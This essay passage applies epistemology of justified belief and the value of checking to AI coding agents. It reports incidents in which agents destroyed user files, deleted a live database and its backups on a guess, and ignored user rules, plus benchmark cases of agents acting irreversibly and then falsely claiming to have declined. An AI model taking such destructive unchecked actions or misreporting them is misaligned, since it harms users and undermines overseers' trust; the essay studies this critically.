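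The same reasoning helps with Weatherson's surgeon, who stops to read the notes for a seventeenth time. With a harm of 1,000, once the pharmacist has found no allergy in the record, she gains nothing by phoning the doctor. If he reported an allergy, the two results would cancel out and return her to a 2 per cent risk, at which she should still hand over the drug. But if the record lists an allergy, phoning him is worthwhile, because what she should do would change if he said there was none. She would learn even less from reading the same record again than from an independent source, because the two results are very likely to match, as Pettigrew points out about trying a locked door twice.

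### What a check would have shown and what it might have shown

Suppose two equally careless pharmacists each fail to open a record, and only one of the records lists an allergy. If we widen ARP, the account of defeat based on Goldman's principle (10), to include external checks, then only the pharmacist whose record lists the allergy has a defeated belief.

By the cost test, both should have looked. Neither could tell which kind of record she had, so each faced an expected cost of 20 if she didn't look and 1.6 if she did. The verdict under ARP depends on what the check would in fact have shown, while the verdict under the cost test depends on what it might have shown, given the information each had.

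The two can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the harm is only 50 and the record does list an allergy, the widened ARP still implies that her belief is defeated. But handing over the drug without checking had an expected harm of 1, which is less than the check's cost of 1.6, so she was right not to check.

The cost test is the better account of carelessness. Nobody can decide whether to look based on what she would find, since she would have to look first. The test also fills a gap in Kornblith's view, which left open how much checking a responsible person does. By this test, Harry was not careless, because he had nothing to gain from thinking about Peter Unger's advice.

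### Where the numbers come from

The result depends heavily on the 2 per cent. If the pharmacist puts the chance that she is wrong at 0.1 per cent, her expected loss is 1 if she hands over the drug unchecked and 1.03 if she opens a perfect record, so by her own figures she shouldn't look. If she is overconfident, following the test will lead her to skip the checks she most needs to make.

One remedy is to use the actual error rate of such memories. Wang and colleagues do something similar for AI agents, treating an agent's stated confidence as one clue among several and estimating the chance of error from past cases. But this raises the generality problem again, because "such memories" could mean all the pharmacist's memories of allergies, her clear ones, or her clear ones about regular customers from a year ago, and these may have different error rates.

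Alternatively, we could use the probability that her evidence supports, whatever she thinks. That seems right for the warned pharmacist, whose figure should reflect the warning even if she ignores it. But then we have to know what her evidence supports before we can do the calculation, so the cost test relies on some account of well-founded belief and can't replace one.

We need a source for the costs too. Wang and colleagues point out that someone has to supply them by hand when the software has no other way to measure the consequences, and that a mistake in them can move the boundary between acting and declining without anyone noticing. We also have to decide whose costs count. If the pharmacist skips the click to save herself trouble, the customer is the one who could have an allergic reaction. If she gave harm to him only a twentieth of its proper weight, then by this test she should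 not look.

### Deciding whether to decide

Estimating these figures takes the pharmacist longer than opening the record. Working out first whether the estimates are worth making would take another calculation, which might not be worth doing either.

A version of this problem arises in software. With ten possible checks that each have two possible results, looking one check ahead takes about 20 evaluations, and looking two ahead can take about 400. The number of evaluations needed for a full plan grows much faster, so Wang and colleagues compute one only as a standard for judging their software.

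The regress of calculations differs from the one in Friedman's story about the stove, where any check can be wrong, so there is always another to make. The cost test can end the regress of checks, because eventually no further result would change what the person does, or the change wouldn't be worth the trouble of checking. It can't end the regress of calculations so easily, because it takes a further calculation to show that another one isn't worth making.

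A better solution is to let people follow simple rules. In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, the subject of Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that we should judge how people inquire in light of their limited abilities and the costs they face, and that quick rules of thumb can be rational in the right environment. A pharmacist, for example, might always open the record before handing over a drug that often causes allergic reactions. That rule works well where records are accurate and load quickly, but not where they are years out of date. We can use the cost test to choose or criticise the rule without asking her to apply the test to each customer.

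This stops the regress, because someone can follow a good rule without first working out that it is good. But in the same Syndicate symposium, Z Quanbeck objects that Thorstad's view is too demanding to support his defence of people's apparent biases. If rational inquiry is whatever has the best results, a pharmacist with a fairly good rule still falls short if she could have followed a better one.

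### The risk of being misled

Good's theorem assumes that people should minimise expected cost. Lara Buchak thinks it can be rational to give bad outcomes more weight than an expected-cost calculation does. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argues that the risk of misleading evidence sometimes outweighs the possible gains from good evidence.

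Many people's choices seem to show this kind of caution. Pettigrew describes a well-known case from Maurice Allais. Many people would take a certain £1 million over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they would also take a 10 per cent chance of £5 million over an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. However they value the money, these choices can't both maximise expected value.

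In one version of Buchak's theory, we value a gamble by starting with its worst outcome. We then add each possible improvement, multiplied by the *square* of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the pharmacist chooses in this way, the harm is 6,500 and the record is free to open but right only 90 per cent of the time. If it agrees with her memory, the remaining risk will seem small enough for her to hand over the drug. So if she looks, there is a 0.2 per cent chance that a mistaken record will lead her to harm the customer, an 11.6 per cent chance that she will withhold the drug, and an 88.2 per cent chance that all will go well. The value of looking is:

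> −6,500 + 0.998² × 6,470 + 0.882² × 30 ≈ −32.5

Withholding the drug without looking is worth −30, so she should refuse to look, even though looking is free. Someone who minimised expected loss would give something up to make the same check.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can even be epistemically commendable. One might instead take that as a reason to doubt that the caution is rational. Either way, the argument does little to justify a pharmacist who skips the check and hands over the drug. On these figures, the cautious pharmacist should skip the check only if the harm is between about 5,900 and 6,600, and then she should withhold the drug. With a harm of 1,000, even she should open the record.

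### Prudence and justification

A more basic objection is that the cost test measures whether it is prudent to check, which has nothing to do with whether a belief is justified. The objection is strong, although "prudent" isn't quite the right word, since most of the harm would fall on the customer. Suppose a long queue raises the cost of opening the record from 1 to 25. Checking now has an expected cost of 25.6, compared with 20 for handing over the drug unchecked, so by this test the pharmacist no longer needs to look. It would be very odd if the queue had made her belief about the allergy better justified.

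Thorstad would accept the objection but deny that it is a problem. In his view, epistemic norms apply to beliefs, while decisions about whether to inquire should be based on everything that matters, including the value of knowledge. He points out that people inquire for practical reasons, such as planning a picnic, and criticise inquiries on practical grounds, such as when they call looking into a conspiracy theory a waste of time. In *Inquiry and the epistemic* (2021), he argues that norms of belief and norms of inquiry address different questions, so a person can satisfy one and violate the other without either norm needing revision.

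Alexandra Peláez replies in the Syndicate symposium that an inquiry can go well or badly regardless of whether it was worth starting. Someone who wastes a week on a conspiracy theory may still weigh the evidence well. That seems true, but it concerns how people carry out a check. It would count against a pharmacist who opened the record and misread it, but it doesn't show that a pharmacist who never opened it made an epistemic mistake.

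We could make the test purely epistemic by counting only accuracy and ignoring practical costs. Pettigrew describes a 1997 theorem by Graham Oddie which shows that, under similar conditions, free evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's degrees of confidence. Such evidence usually raises expected accuracy, though, so almost every check would pass. Even when the harm is 100 and the 90 per cent record can't change what the pharmacist does, opening it would still raise her expected accuracy. Pettigrew accepts that, from a purely epistemic point of view, there is nearly always some further evidence worth having until a person is certain. If justified belief required every check that would improve expected accuracy, almost nobody would have any justified beliefs.

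## What do these standards require of an AI agent that can check before it acts?

An AI agent here is a language model that acts through software tools. The model writes a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. Other software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model works from next. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, notes that some actions taken with tools, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to reverse.

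An AI agent can have beliefs in at least a modest sense. If it states that a folder exists and issues commands that make sense only if the folder exists, we can say it believes this, whether or not it is conscious. Process reliabilism applies easily to these beliefs, because on that theory a belief's justification depends on how often the process that produced it yields true beliefs. Evidentialism applies if we treat the agent's context (the text it is working from) as the main part of its evidence. But Goldman, Goldberg and the others were writing about people, so what their theories imply for software is a matter of interpretation, and no experiment has established it.

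### Rereading, reasoning and looking

An agent can check internally, by rereading its context or reasoning for longer, or externally, by calling a tool or asking the user. For people, external checks often take much more effort than internal ones, since remembering something takes a moment and a trip to the archives can take a day. For an agent, listing the contents of a folder may take about as much effort as writing another paragraph of reasoning. If Goldman had excluded new evidence only to avoid demanding too much effort, he would have little reason to exclude it for an agent.

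His distinction is still useful, though. Suppose two agents each run a command to create a folder, and both commands fail. The first agent's context contains an error message, which it overlooks. The second agent's context contains no sign of the failure. Both go on as if the folder existed. Listing the files would correct either agent. Rereading its context would also correct the first, but the second could reason at length without discovering the failure. Only the first agent handled its information badly. The two also need different fixes. A developer would have to get the first to take account of error messages and the second to check whether its commands worked.

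Counting every easy tool call as an internal check would bring back the problem of the two pharmacists whose records differ, because an agent's justification would depend on the contents of a disk it hadn't examined. Making the check easier doesn't solve that problem, but it does make skipping the check harder to excuse, since the cost test applies equally to rereading and looking.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes a case much like the warned pharmacist's. A developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent changed the settings of the system that stored the users' accounts. The developer complained that this had destroyed user data. The agent then tried another change that would have deleted the accounts again. The complaint was already in its context, so the agent could have avoided the second attempt without looking anything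 up.

It isn't always clear what an agent's context contains. According to OpenAI's 2025 document, when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software cuts it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts. An error message from earlier in the day might then survive only in a log file, and the agent would have to open the log to find what an internal check would once have found.

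An agent can also look at something and see only part of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a user complaint that Gemini CLI, Google's program for letting its Gemini model run commands on a user's computer, read fragments of large files and then overwrote the whole files with those fragments. If the output was marked as incomplete, the agent failed to use evidence it had. If it wasn't, the agent could have discovered the problem only by looking again.

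### Which checks are available to an agent?

It is easier to find out whether an AI agent has been given the means to check, and told about them, than whether a person has. According to OpenAI's 2025 document, a message to the model lists the available tools and includes some documentation for each. Anyone who can see that message can find out whether it mentions a tool for listing files, but nobody can look up what the pharmacist learned in training in the same way.

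Users can write rules for what an agent may do, but the software doesn't always follow them. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public complaints about coding agents, describes a user whose Gemini CLI showed fourteen rules against certain commands as active. The agent still deleted a branch, a separate line of work on the code, twice. Users of OpenAI's Codex Desktop had the opposite problem. They had given it full access and authorized particular deletions, but the software rejected the deletions with no explanation except "blocked by policy". So a user might allow a check that the software then refuses to run, which makes the check available in one sense but not in another.

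If an agent is allowed fifty more tool calls, it can use one to list a folder. But it may have a hundred beliefs it could check, and the limit doesn't determine which fifty it should check. The archaeologist who could pay for any one survey but not all of them had the same difficulty.

The user's attention is harder to measure. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users decide when and how often it must ask before acting, and that some let it run with fewer interruptions to save time. Their settings are good evidence of how much they dislike being interrupted, but someone who doesn't want questions about small edits may still want one before the agent deletes the only copy of a file. Asking too often can also make users less careful, since someone who has approved forty harmless commands may not read the next one.

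The tool list and the settings don't show whether the agent could have thought of the check. Because a model's output usually varies from run to run, engineers can investigate this by restoring the same context, running the model 1,000 times and counting how often it checks before it acts, which is impossible with the pharmacist. If it checks in 900 runs, the check was surely available in the run where it didn't. If it checks in three, it is hard to say. If it never checks, but always does once somebody adds "check your work" to the instructions, it is like the pharmacist who would have remembered the winter prescription if anyone had mentioned the doctor's name. We still have to decide how likely a check must be to count as available.

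### The folder that was never created

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the event to 21 July and treats it as an allegation based on Gupta's own report. According to the database's fuller account, *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), Gupta asked the agent to rename a directory and move its contents into a new directory inside it. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename the directory it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.

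The command to create the folder failed, but the agent reportedly carried on as if it had worked. When the Windows move command gets a destination that doesn't exist, it renames the file instead. The agent gave each file the same new name, so each one overwrote the one before and only the last was left.

The agent falsely believed that the folder existed. The obvious check was to list the folder before moving anything, which would have taken one short command. Programmers call this a "read-after-write" check. Even checking after the first file had moved would have been in time, because the first renaming destroyed nothing.

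It's less clear what evidence the agent had. In a message that a commenter quoted on the website frontpage, the agent wrote that the command had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the moves as successful. If the command did fail silently, the belief was reasonable, because commands that report no error have usually worked. Goldman and the evidentialists could then both call it justified. If the agent ignored an error message, both would call the belief unjustified. But if the command normally prints a confirmation, the missing confirmation was a warning even without an error message, much as the lack of any sign that he is clairvoyant should have been for Norman.

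The agent's own explanation doesn't settle this. In the same message, it wrote that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location, but according to Gupta's analysis, it had overwritten them. Since the agent was wrong about what had happened to the files, it may also have been wrong about the folder.

On Goldberg's view, if Gupta was entitled to expect the agent to look, the belief was unjustified whether or not there was an error message. A customer might well expect this of a careful technician. But Google had only recently launched Gemini CLI, and there was probably no settled practice yet for such agents that could support the expectation.

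The cost test gives a clearer answer. Suppose such commands fail without warning once in 1,000 times, and an agent that finds the failure can easily fix it. Checking is then worthwhile if losing the files would be more than 1,000 times as bad as running one more command, as it would be for almost anyone's only copy of their work. So the agent should have checked even if its belief was reasonable.

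However, the agent also wrote that its security limits prevented it from searching outside the project directory. If the new folder was supposed to be outside it, the agent may have had permission to move files to a place where it had no permission to look. In that case, it should have asked Gupta to look before it moved anything.

### The PocketOS database

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, described a larger loss in 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the company was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the service that stored the data. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, though the company eventually recovered the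 data.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and Tom's Hardware quotes its answer. The agent had been trying to fix a problem with login credentials. It wrote that it had guessed that deleting a "staging" volume, which is storage for a test version of the system, would affect only that version. It hadn't checked whether the live system used the same volume, and it hadn't read Railway's documentation. It wrote that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution.

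If the agent's account is right, its belief was unjustified even apart from the skipped checks. Guesswork is one of Goldman's examples of an unreliable process, and a guess doesn't fit anyone's evidence. The checks would have given the agent a chance to replace the guess with something better. But a model explaining a disaster can produce a plausible confession whether or not it describes what happened, and the agent produced this one with the outcome already in its context. If everything the agent had read described the volume as part of the test system, the belief may have been well supported, and the case is more like Gupta's.

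In the table, "Goldman" means principle (10) with new evidence excluded.

| | Gemini CLI | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The new folder exists | The deletion will affect only the test system |
| Available check | List the folder | Look up the volume, read the documentation or ask Crane |
| Cost of the check | One short command | A command, some reading or an interruption |
| Goldman | Justified if there was no sign of failure | Unjustified if it was a guess |
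| Feldman and Conee | Justified if there was no sign of failure | Unjustified if it was a guess |
| Goldberg | Unjustified if users were entitled to expect the check | Unjustified, either as a guess or because of such an expectation |
| Cost test | Wrong to act without looking | Wrong to act without checking |

The last row doesn't depend on the disputed details. It also doesn't depend on the recovery of the PocketOS data, because the agent had no good reason to count on that recovery when it sent the request.

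Hawthorne and Stanley would also fault both actions, since a false belief isn't knowledge. But their principle gives no reason to fault an agent that skipped the same check but knew that the folder existed and moved the files safely. Brown's surgeon example suggests that this agent might be at fault too.

### What developers ask of their agents

Developers have published some guidance on these matters, mostly about actions. In its 2025 document, OpenAI asks the model to take extra care when a tool could have effects that are hard to reverse, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. In March 2026, OpenAI said it expects agents to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

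OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that the model should check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

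Asking the user for confirmation would have helped more in Crane's case than in Gupta's. Crane would surely have refused if the agent had asked whether to delete a volume that might hold the live database. But if Gemini CLI had asked Gupta whether to move the files into the new folder, he would probably have said yes, since he had asked for that. His answer would not have shown whether the folder was there. So an agent can ask for confirmation before every irreversible action and still act on a false belief that one command would have corrected.

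Mowshowitz also reports that the revision lets users override the principle about controlling and communicating side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. He regrets this, though he reports an AI model's opinion that the change makes no practical difference. Under another rule, which users cannot override, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless it has explicit instructions otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This rule is sensible because an agent that believes nothing real is at stake will see no reason to check.

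These documents describe what OpenAI is aiming for. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the company says the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" the guidance.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's rules of action. A rule to list a folder before moving files into it would have saved Gupta's work, and anyone could tell whether the agent had followed it, but it would not have prevented the loss at PocketOS. A generally careful agent might have avoided both losses, but it is harder to establish that an agent is careful than that it ran a particular command.

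### Who answers for a skipped check?

Gemini CLI told Gupta that its review of the commands confirmed its "gross incompetence". That apology didn't make it answerable in any useful sense, since it could neither restore the files nor compensate him. Having beliefs in the modest sense also isn't enough to deserve blame. Somebody else has to answer for the skipped check, and the candidates are the people who could have made the agent check or prevented the harm when it didn't.

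In Gupta's case, Google made both the model and the program that ran its commands, so it could have trained the model to confirm such steps or had the program confirm them automatically. Responsibility is more divided in the PocketOS case. Anthropic could have trained the model to check first, Cursor's makers could have required approval for the deletion, and Railway could have demanded a second confirmation before deleting a database along with its backups. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the deletion partly to PocketOS's decision to give the agent access to the live system.

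Newsroom America's account of OpenAI's guidance suggests a similar division of labour. OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. This division is a reasonable starting point, but it only describes who controls what, and people can control something without knowing that it is dangerous. A newcomer who accepts the standard settings is less to blame than an engineer who turns off every confirmation and connects the agent to a live database.

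Users sometimes accept part of the blame. Grigorev, whom one of these agents had harmed, told Fortune he hoped people would learn "from mistakes I made" and build safeguards into their work. But a user can take precautions and still lose data. Gemini CLI deleted a branch despite a user's fourteen rules meant to prevent it, which the program had shown as active. Whoever built that control is more responsible than the person who relied on it.

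On Goldberg's view, published guidance may affect who is responsible. If a company announces that its agents take extra care before deleting files, its customers are better entitled to expect that care. On this view, the company could also make its agents' unchecked beliefs better justified just by promising less. Simion's objection about bad social practices applies here too, because lowering customers' expectations doesn't improve an agent's grounds for thinking that a folder exists.

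## Do AI agents check when they should?

It is easier to test whether an AI agent checks when it should than whether a pharmacist does, because researchers can invent a task for the agent, set every probability and cost in it, and calculate the best choice. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) does this for 324 scenarios in which a language model works with an unreliable partner, such as an adviser or another AI agent. The model makes three successive decisions in each scenario, such as whether to rely on the partner, test it, help it or do without it. The prompt states the rules and costs, and the right choice is the one with the lowest expected total cost.

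In one scenario, the model has to get three jobs done. The first and last are of type X, and the second is of type Y. Its partner has a 70 per cent chance of being good at each type. The partner succeeds 90 per cent of the time at work it is good at and 30 per cent of the time at other work. After the first job, a software change may alter how good the partner is at X. For the last job, the model can either delegate to the partner for free and lose 12 if the partner fails, or pay 3.5 for a backup that always works.

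If the partner succeeded at the first job, it has a 73.5 per cent chance of succeeding at the last. Delegating then has an expected loss of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, so the model should delegate. If the partner failed at the first job, delegating has an expected loss of 5.88, so the model should use the backup. The result of the second job makes no difference, because it gives no information about X.

### Needless tests and missed ones

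OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 96.9 per cent of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5 to 81.5 per cent.

In 74 of the scenarios, the model first had to decide whether to pay for a test of one of two contributors, one of whom might later be replaced. The test was worth its price in 42 of these and not in the other 32.

| Model | Needless tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
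|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 |

Taken together, the models bought a needless test about 48 per cent of the time. When a test was worthwhile, they skipped it in about 7 per cent of cases and made some other mistake, such as testing the wrong contributor, in another 7 per cent.

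By contrast, the agents in the Gemini CLI and PocketOS failures checked too little. The difference may be that Chu and Huang's prompts list the test as an option and state its price, whereas a deployed agent usually has to think of the check itself. The benchmark measures whether a model can judge whether to make a check it has been told about.

In one case, six of the seven models bought a test that wasn't worth its cost, and only Sol skipped it. An archive team could pay 0.30 to try out a junior source of counterexamples, but the result would reduce its expected later losses by only 0.046. Buying the test therefore raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Gemini's trial succeeded and its later choices were all optimal, so anyone who looked only at those choices would have missed the mistake.

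That test had some value, but 61 of the 108 needless tests would have had none even if they had been free, because they could not have lowered the model's expected later costs. The model learned more about a contributor from them but gained no reason to act differently.

The same models often overlooked information that wasn't labelled as a test. In 15 scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more immediately but revealed something useful about the partner. For example, a route planner could reserve two advisers' routes at an immediate expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser at 1.860. Reserving both would reveal only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser would reveal whether that adviser was any good, which lowered the expected cost over all three stages from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet chose the initially cheaper option in 14 of the 15 scenarios, and Haiku chose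 it in all 15.

Chu and Huang also compared seven of these scenarios with versions in which the model could buy similar information as an audit. Sonnet correctly bought the audit all seven times, but never chose correctly when the information came from ordinary work. The audit purchases are weak evidence of good judgment, since Sonnet also bought 29 of the 32 tests that weren't worth buying.

Each model went through each scenario only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The scoring also counted an answer as wrong if the program couldn't read it, which lowered the overall scores of DeepSeek and Qwen in particular.

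### Is the mistake in the belief or in the choice?

These scores measure whether a model made the choice with the lowest expected cost, not whether its beliefs were justified. A model can judge a partner's reliability correctly and still waste money on a test.

To separate the two, Chu and Huang reran 24 of the scenarios and told the models the exact probabilities at each stage. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Haiku corrected six of its eight but made five new ones, so each model made only one fewer mistake overall. At least some of the bad choices therefore didn't come from bad estimates of the partner.

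Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, got a much larger improvement on a simpler puzzle. One of three boxes contains a prize. The model can guess at once or look inside boxes first, but each look shrinks the prize. If a look would halve the prize and one box is 90 per cent likely to hold it, the model should guess, because even a certain win after looking would yield only half the prize. If a look would shrink the prize by a tenth and no box is more than 40 per cent likely to hold it, the model should look.

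A small model, Qwen3-8B, followed the best policy in 23 per cent of 100 puzzles when it didn't know the probabilities, and in 94 per cent when it did. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because nobody could reliably find the best policy without the probabilities. The more informative result came when Ding and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Even with the probabilities, it then followed the best policy in only 20 per cent of puzzles, so it needed both the probabilities and the reasoning.

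The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks, which require estimating the probabilities first. In one task, the model answers factual questions and can give up some reward to look something up first. The model's stated confidence was badly wrong, so Ding and colleagues corrected it using the model's record on other questions. With the corrected figures, its average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293.

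In another task, the model has to write code to read a data file without knowing the file's format, though the file's name gives a clue. It can test its assumptions about the format first or just run the code. When Ding and colleagues trained the model by rewarding good results, it learned to run at least one test before its first attempt, however small the penalty for trying the code straight away. A model trained with explicit probabilities for each format varied its approach with the penalties, but its average reward was only 3.5 per cent higher. The fixed habit was therefore a fairly good rule of thumb, which gives some support to Thorstad's view that simple rules can be rational in the right environment.

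Some checking seems to depend on things that have no bearing on whether a check is worthwhile. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a simulated door and a register of which keys worked. Yin told the model in the prompt that it could inspect a key first, but that this would only repeat what was in the register. The model inspected a key before opening the door in 14 of 48 sessions. In another 48 sessions, Yin preceded the task with an exchange in which the user remarked that penguins are birds and the assistant replied "Understood." The model never inspected a key in these sessions. It opened the door every time in both conditions.

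In a smaller follow-up, the model inspected first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was listed first. A second look might guard against misreading the register, but a remark about penguins doesn't change how useful that is. In three of the 14 sessions with an inspection, the model had already named the right key.

Yin tested only one model, with prompts in Chinese, so we can't tell how common this is. One way to find out whether a check was available to an agent is to rerun the agent many times from the same context. Yin's result complicates this method, because the agent might check in a third of the runs, but in none of them if someone had made small talk first.

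### Warnings the agent already has

Other experiments come closer to testing justification, because the information that should change the model's answer is already in its context.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that something they learned earlier is out of date. In its main example, a user tells an assistant that he enjoys cycling to work every day. Months later he says he has broken his leg. He never says he has stopped cycling, but an assistant planning his commute should work that out. The benchmark has 400 situations like this, each in a long history of conversations about other things.

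Chao and colleagues asked the models three kinds of question. They asked directly whether the old fact was still true, asked for help with something that depended on it, and made requests that took it for granted, such as for a bicycle maintenance plan. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 per cent right overall. The table separates cases where both remarks are about the same thing, such as the user's city, from cases like the broken leg, where a change in one fact affects another.

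| Question put to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same subject | Different subject |
|---|---|---|
| Is the old fact still true? | 92% | 69% |
| A request that depends on it | 71% | 55% |
| A question that assumes it | 30% | 14% |

These failures are like the pharmacist's failure to connect the winter prescription with the doctor's habit. The model already has the information it needs, so an internal check would be enough. It is less clear that the model has an unjustified belief. If it answers correctly when asked directly whether the user has moved, but goes along with a question that assumes he hasn't, it may just be following the user's lead. Chao and colleagues published these results in May 2026, and newer models may do better.

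*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop before acting when they should. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one version of each task the agent should go ahead, and in the other a single change, such as a failed tool or a contradiction in the instructions, means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5 per cent of the pairs.

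Some agents recognised the problem only after doing something they couldn't undo. Seven of the models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6 per cent of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it acted and then claimed to have declined. This is worse than an ordinary mistake because the user has no reason to look for the damage.

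In some tasks, the reason to stop emerged only while the agent was working. In 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, the agent carried on after the reason had appeared in a tool's output. Like the warned pharmacist, these agents could have stopped without looking anything up.

The agents were also no more careful when their actions would change something. They refused in 63 per cent of cases where the task was to act and 62 per cent where it was only to report. By the cost test, they should generally have been more cautious about acting, since a mistaken report is usually easier to correct than a cancelled flight. One reason to treat these figures with some caution is that an automated process wrote the tasks, though each of three people who reviewed a sample of 100 pairs judged at least 94 well designed.

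Checking after an action can prevent a false report, even when it is too late to reverse the action, as with a cancelled flight. In an experiment described in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), agents checked whether their actions had worked as intended before reporting success or failure. On a scale that penalised false reports, this improved the score by 0.35 for a Qwen model and 0.48 for a DeepSeek model. It made no difference for a GPT model, which was already cautious about claiming success.

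### A gate for remembered facts

Developers can have a separate program, rather than the agent, decide when to check. Wang and colleagues built one, called AMV-Guard, for agents that act on memories from earlier sessions.

In the shipping address example, the agent should confirm the remembered address only before sending something valuable. It couldn't make that distinction using a score based only on the memory's age, source and recorded confidence, because those are the same whatever it is sending. If the agent can't confirm the address, it should decline to send the valuable item.

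The gate is between the model that proposes an action and the software that carries it out. It lists the facts the action relies on. Sending a text message, for instance, relies on having the right number and on the phone having a signal. The gate then estimates how likely each fact is to be wrong, using clues such as its age and source.

Next, it calculates the net value of each possible check and makes the best one if any is worth making. It recalculates after each result. Finally, it allows the action, declines it, or sends it back to the agent with the new information so the agent can propose something else.

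Wang and colleagues tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools such as messages, contacts and settings. They let the agent store its memories, then changed some of the facts without telling it. They compared the gate with a static version that had the same information but did not adapt its checking as results came in.

| Policy | Cases where a harmful action passed | Average checking cost | Cases where an action was allowed | Tasks completed |
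|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.23% |
| Always verify | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 74.58% |
| Static version | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 72.34% |
| Gate | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 73.91% |

The gate let no harmful actions through and used a third fewer resources on checking than the static version. Verifying everything used more resources and was less safe, probably because some checks gave wrong answers and some facts could not be checked.

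The gate allowed every safe action that the agent first proposed, so the fact that it allowed an action in only 44 per cent of cases doesn't show that it was overcautious. Always proceeding did harm in two thirds of the cases, so at most a third of the first proposals were safe. The other actions the gate allowed were probably ones that the agent proposed after the gate sent back its first attempt. A gate like this should allow more actions in everyday use, where fewer memories would be wrong.

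In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the idea behind the shipping example by varying how much harm a mistake would do while keeping the action and the memories the same. The gate checked in none of the low-harm cases, 15.8 per cent of the medium-harm cases and 62.8 per cent of the high-harm cases. Since the memories were equally well supported each time, the gate's checking depended on whether they were good enough to act on, not on whether they were justified.

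The results depended heavily on letting the gate look two checks ahead when no single check seemed worthwhile. With the settings Wang and colleagues chose, the gate allowed 100 per cent of the safe actions when it could look ahead this way, but only 17 per cent when it couldn't.

The gate also can't prevent some harms, because it can't check facts it didn't list and it misses some cases where the agent misunderstood what the user wanted. When Wang and colleagues included harm from bad plans and misread requests, the rate rose from zero to 7.03 per cent.

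The gate did less well in AppWorld, another simulation, where agents use everyday apps. Wang and colleagues transferred only the part that decides whether to check, act or decline, and readjusted it for the new setting. The gate let harmful actions through in 7.89 per cent of cases, compared with 18.95 per cent for always proceeding. But it also blocked about three in ten safe actions, and the agent completed 28 per cent of its tasks instead of 35.5 per cent. The gate allowed an action in 57 per cent of cases. Compared with the static version, it spent 21 per cent less on checking but completed slightly fewer tasks. Whether preventing harmful actions justifies completing fewer tasks depends on how bad those actions are.

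### When the check itself goes wrong

The gate needs an accurate estimate of how reliable each check is, and that reliability can change without anyone noticing. For example, a program that runs tests on new code might break and start passing everything.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, analyse this mathematically. In their simplest model, a long chain of agents pass work along. Each agent introduces a new error with probability *g*, and a check catches an error in the work it received with probability *ρ*. The share of faulty work eventually settles at:

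> *g* / (*g* + *ρ* − *gρ*)

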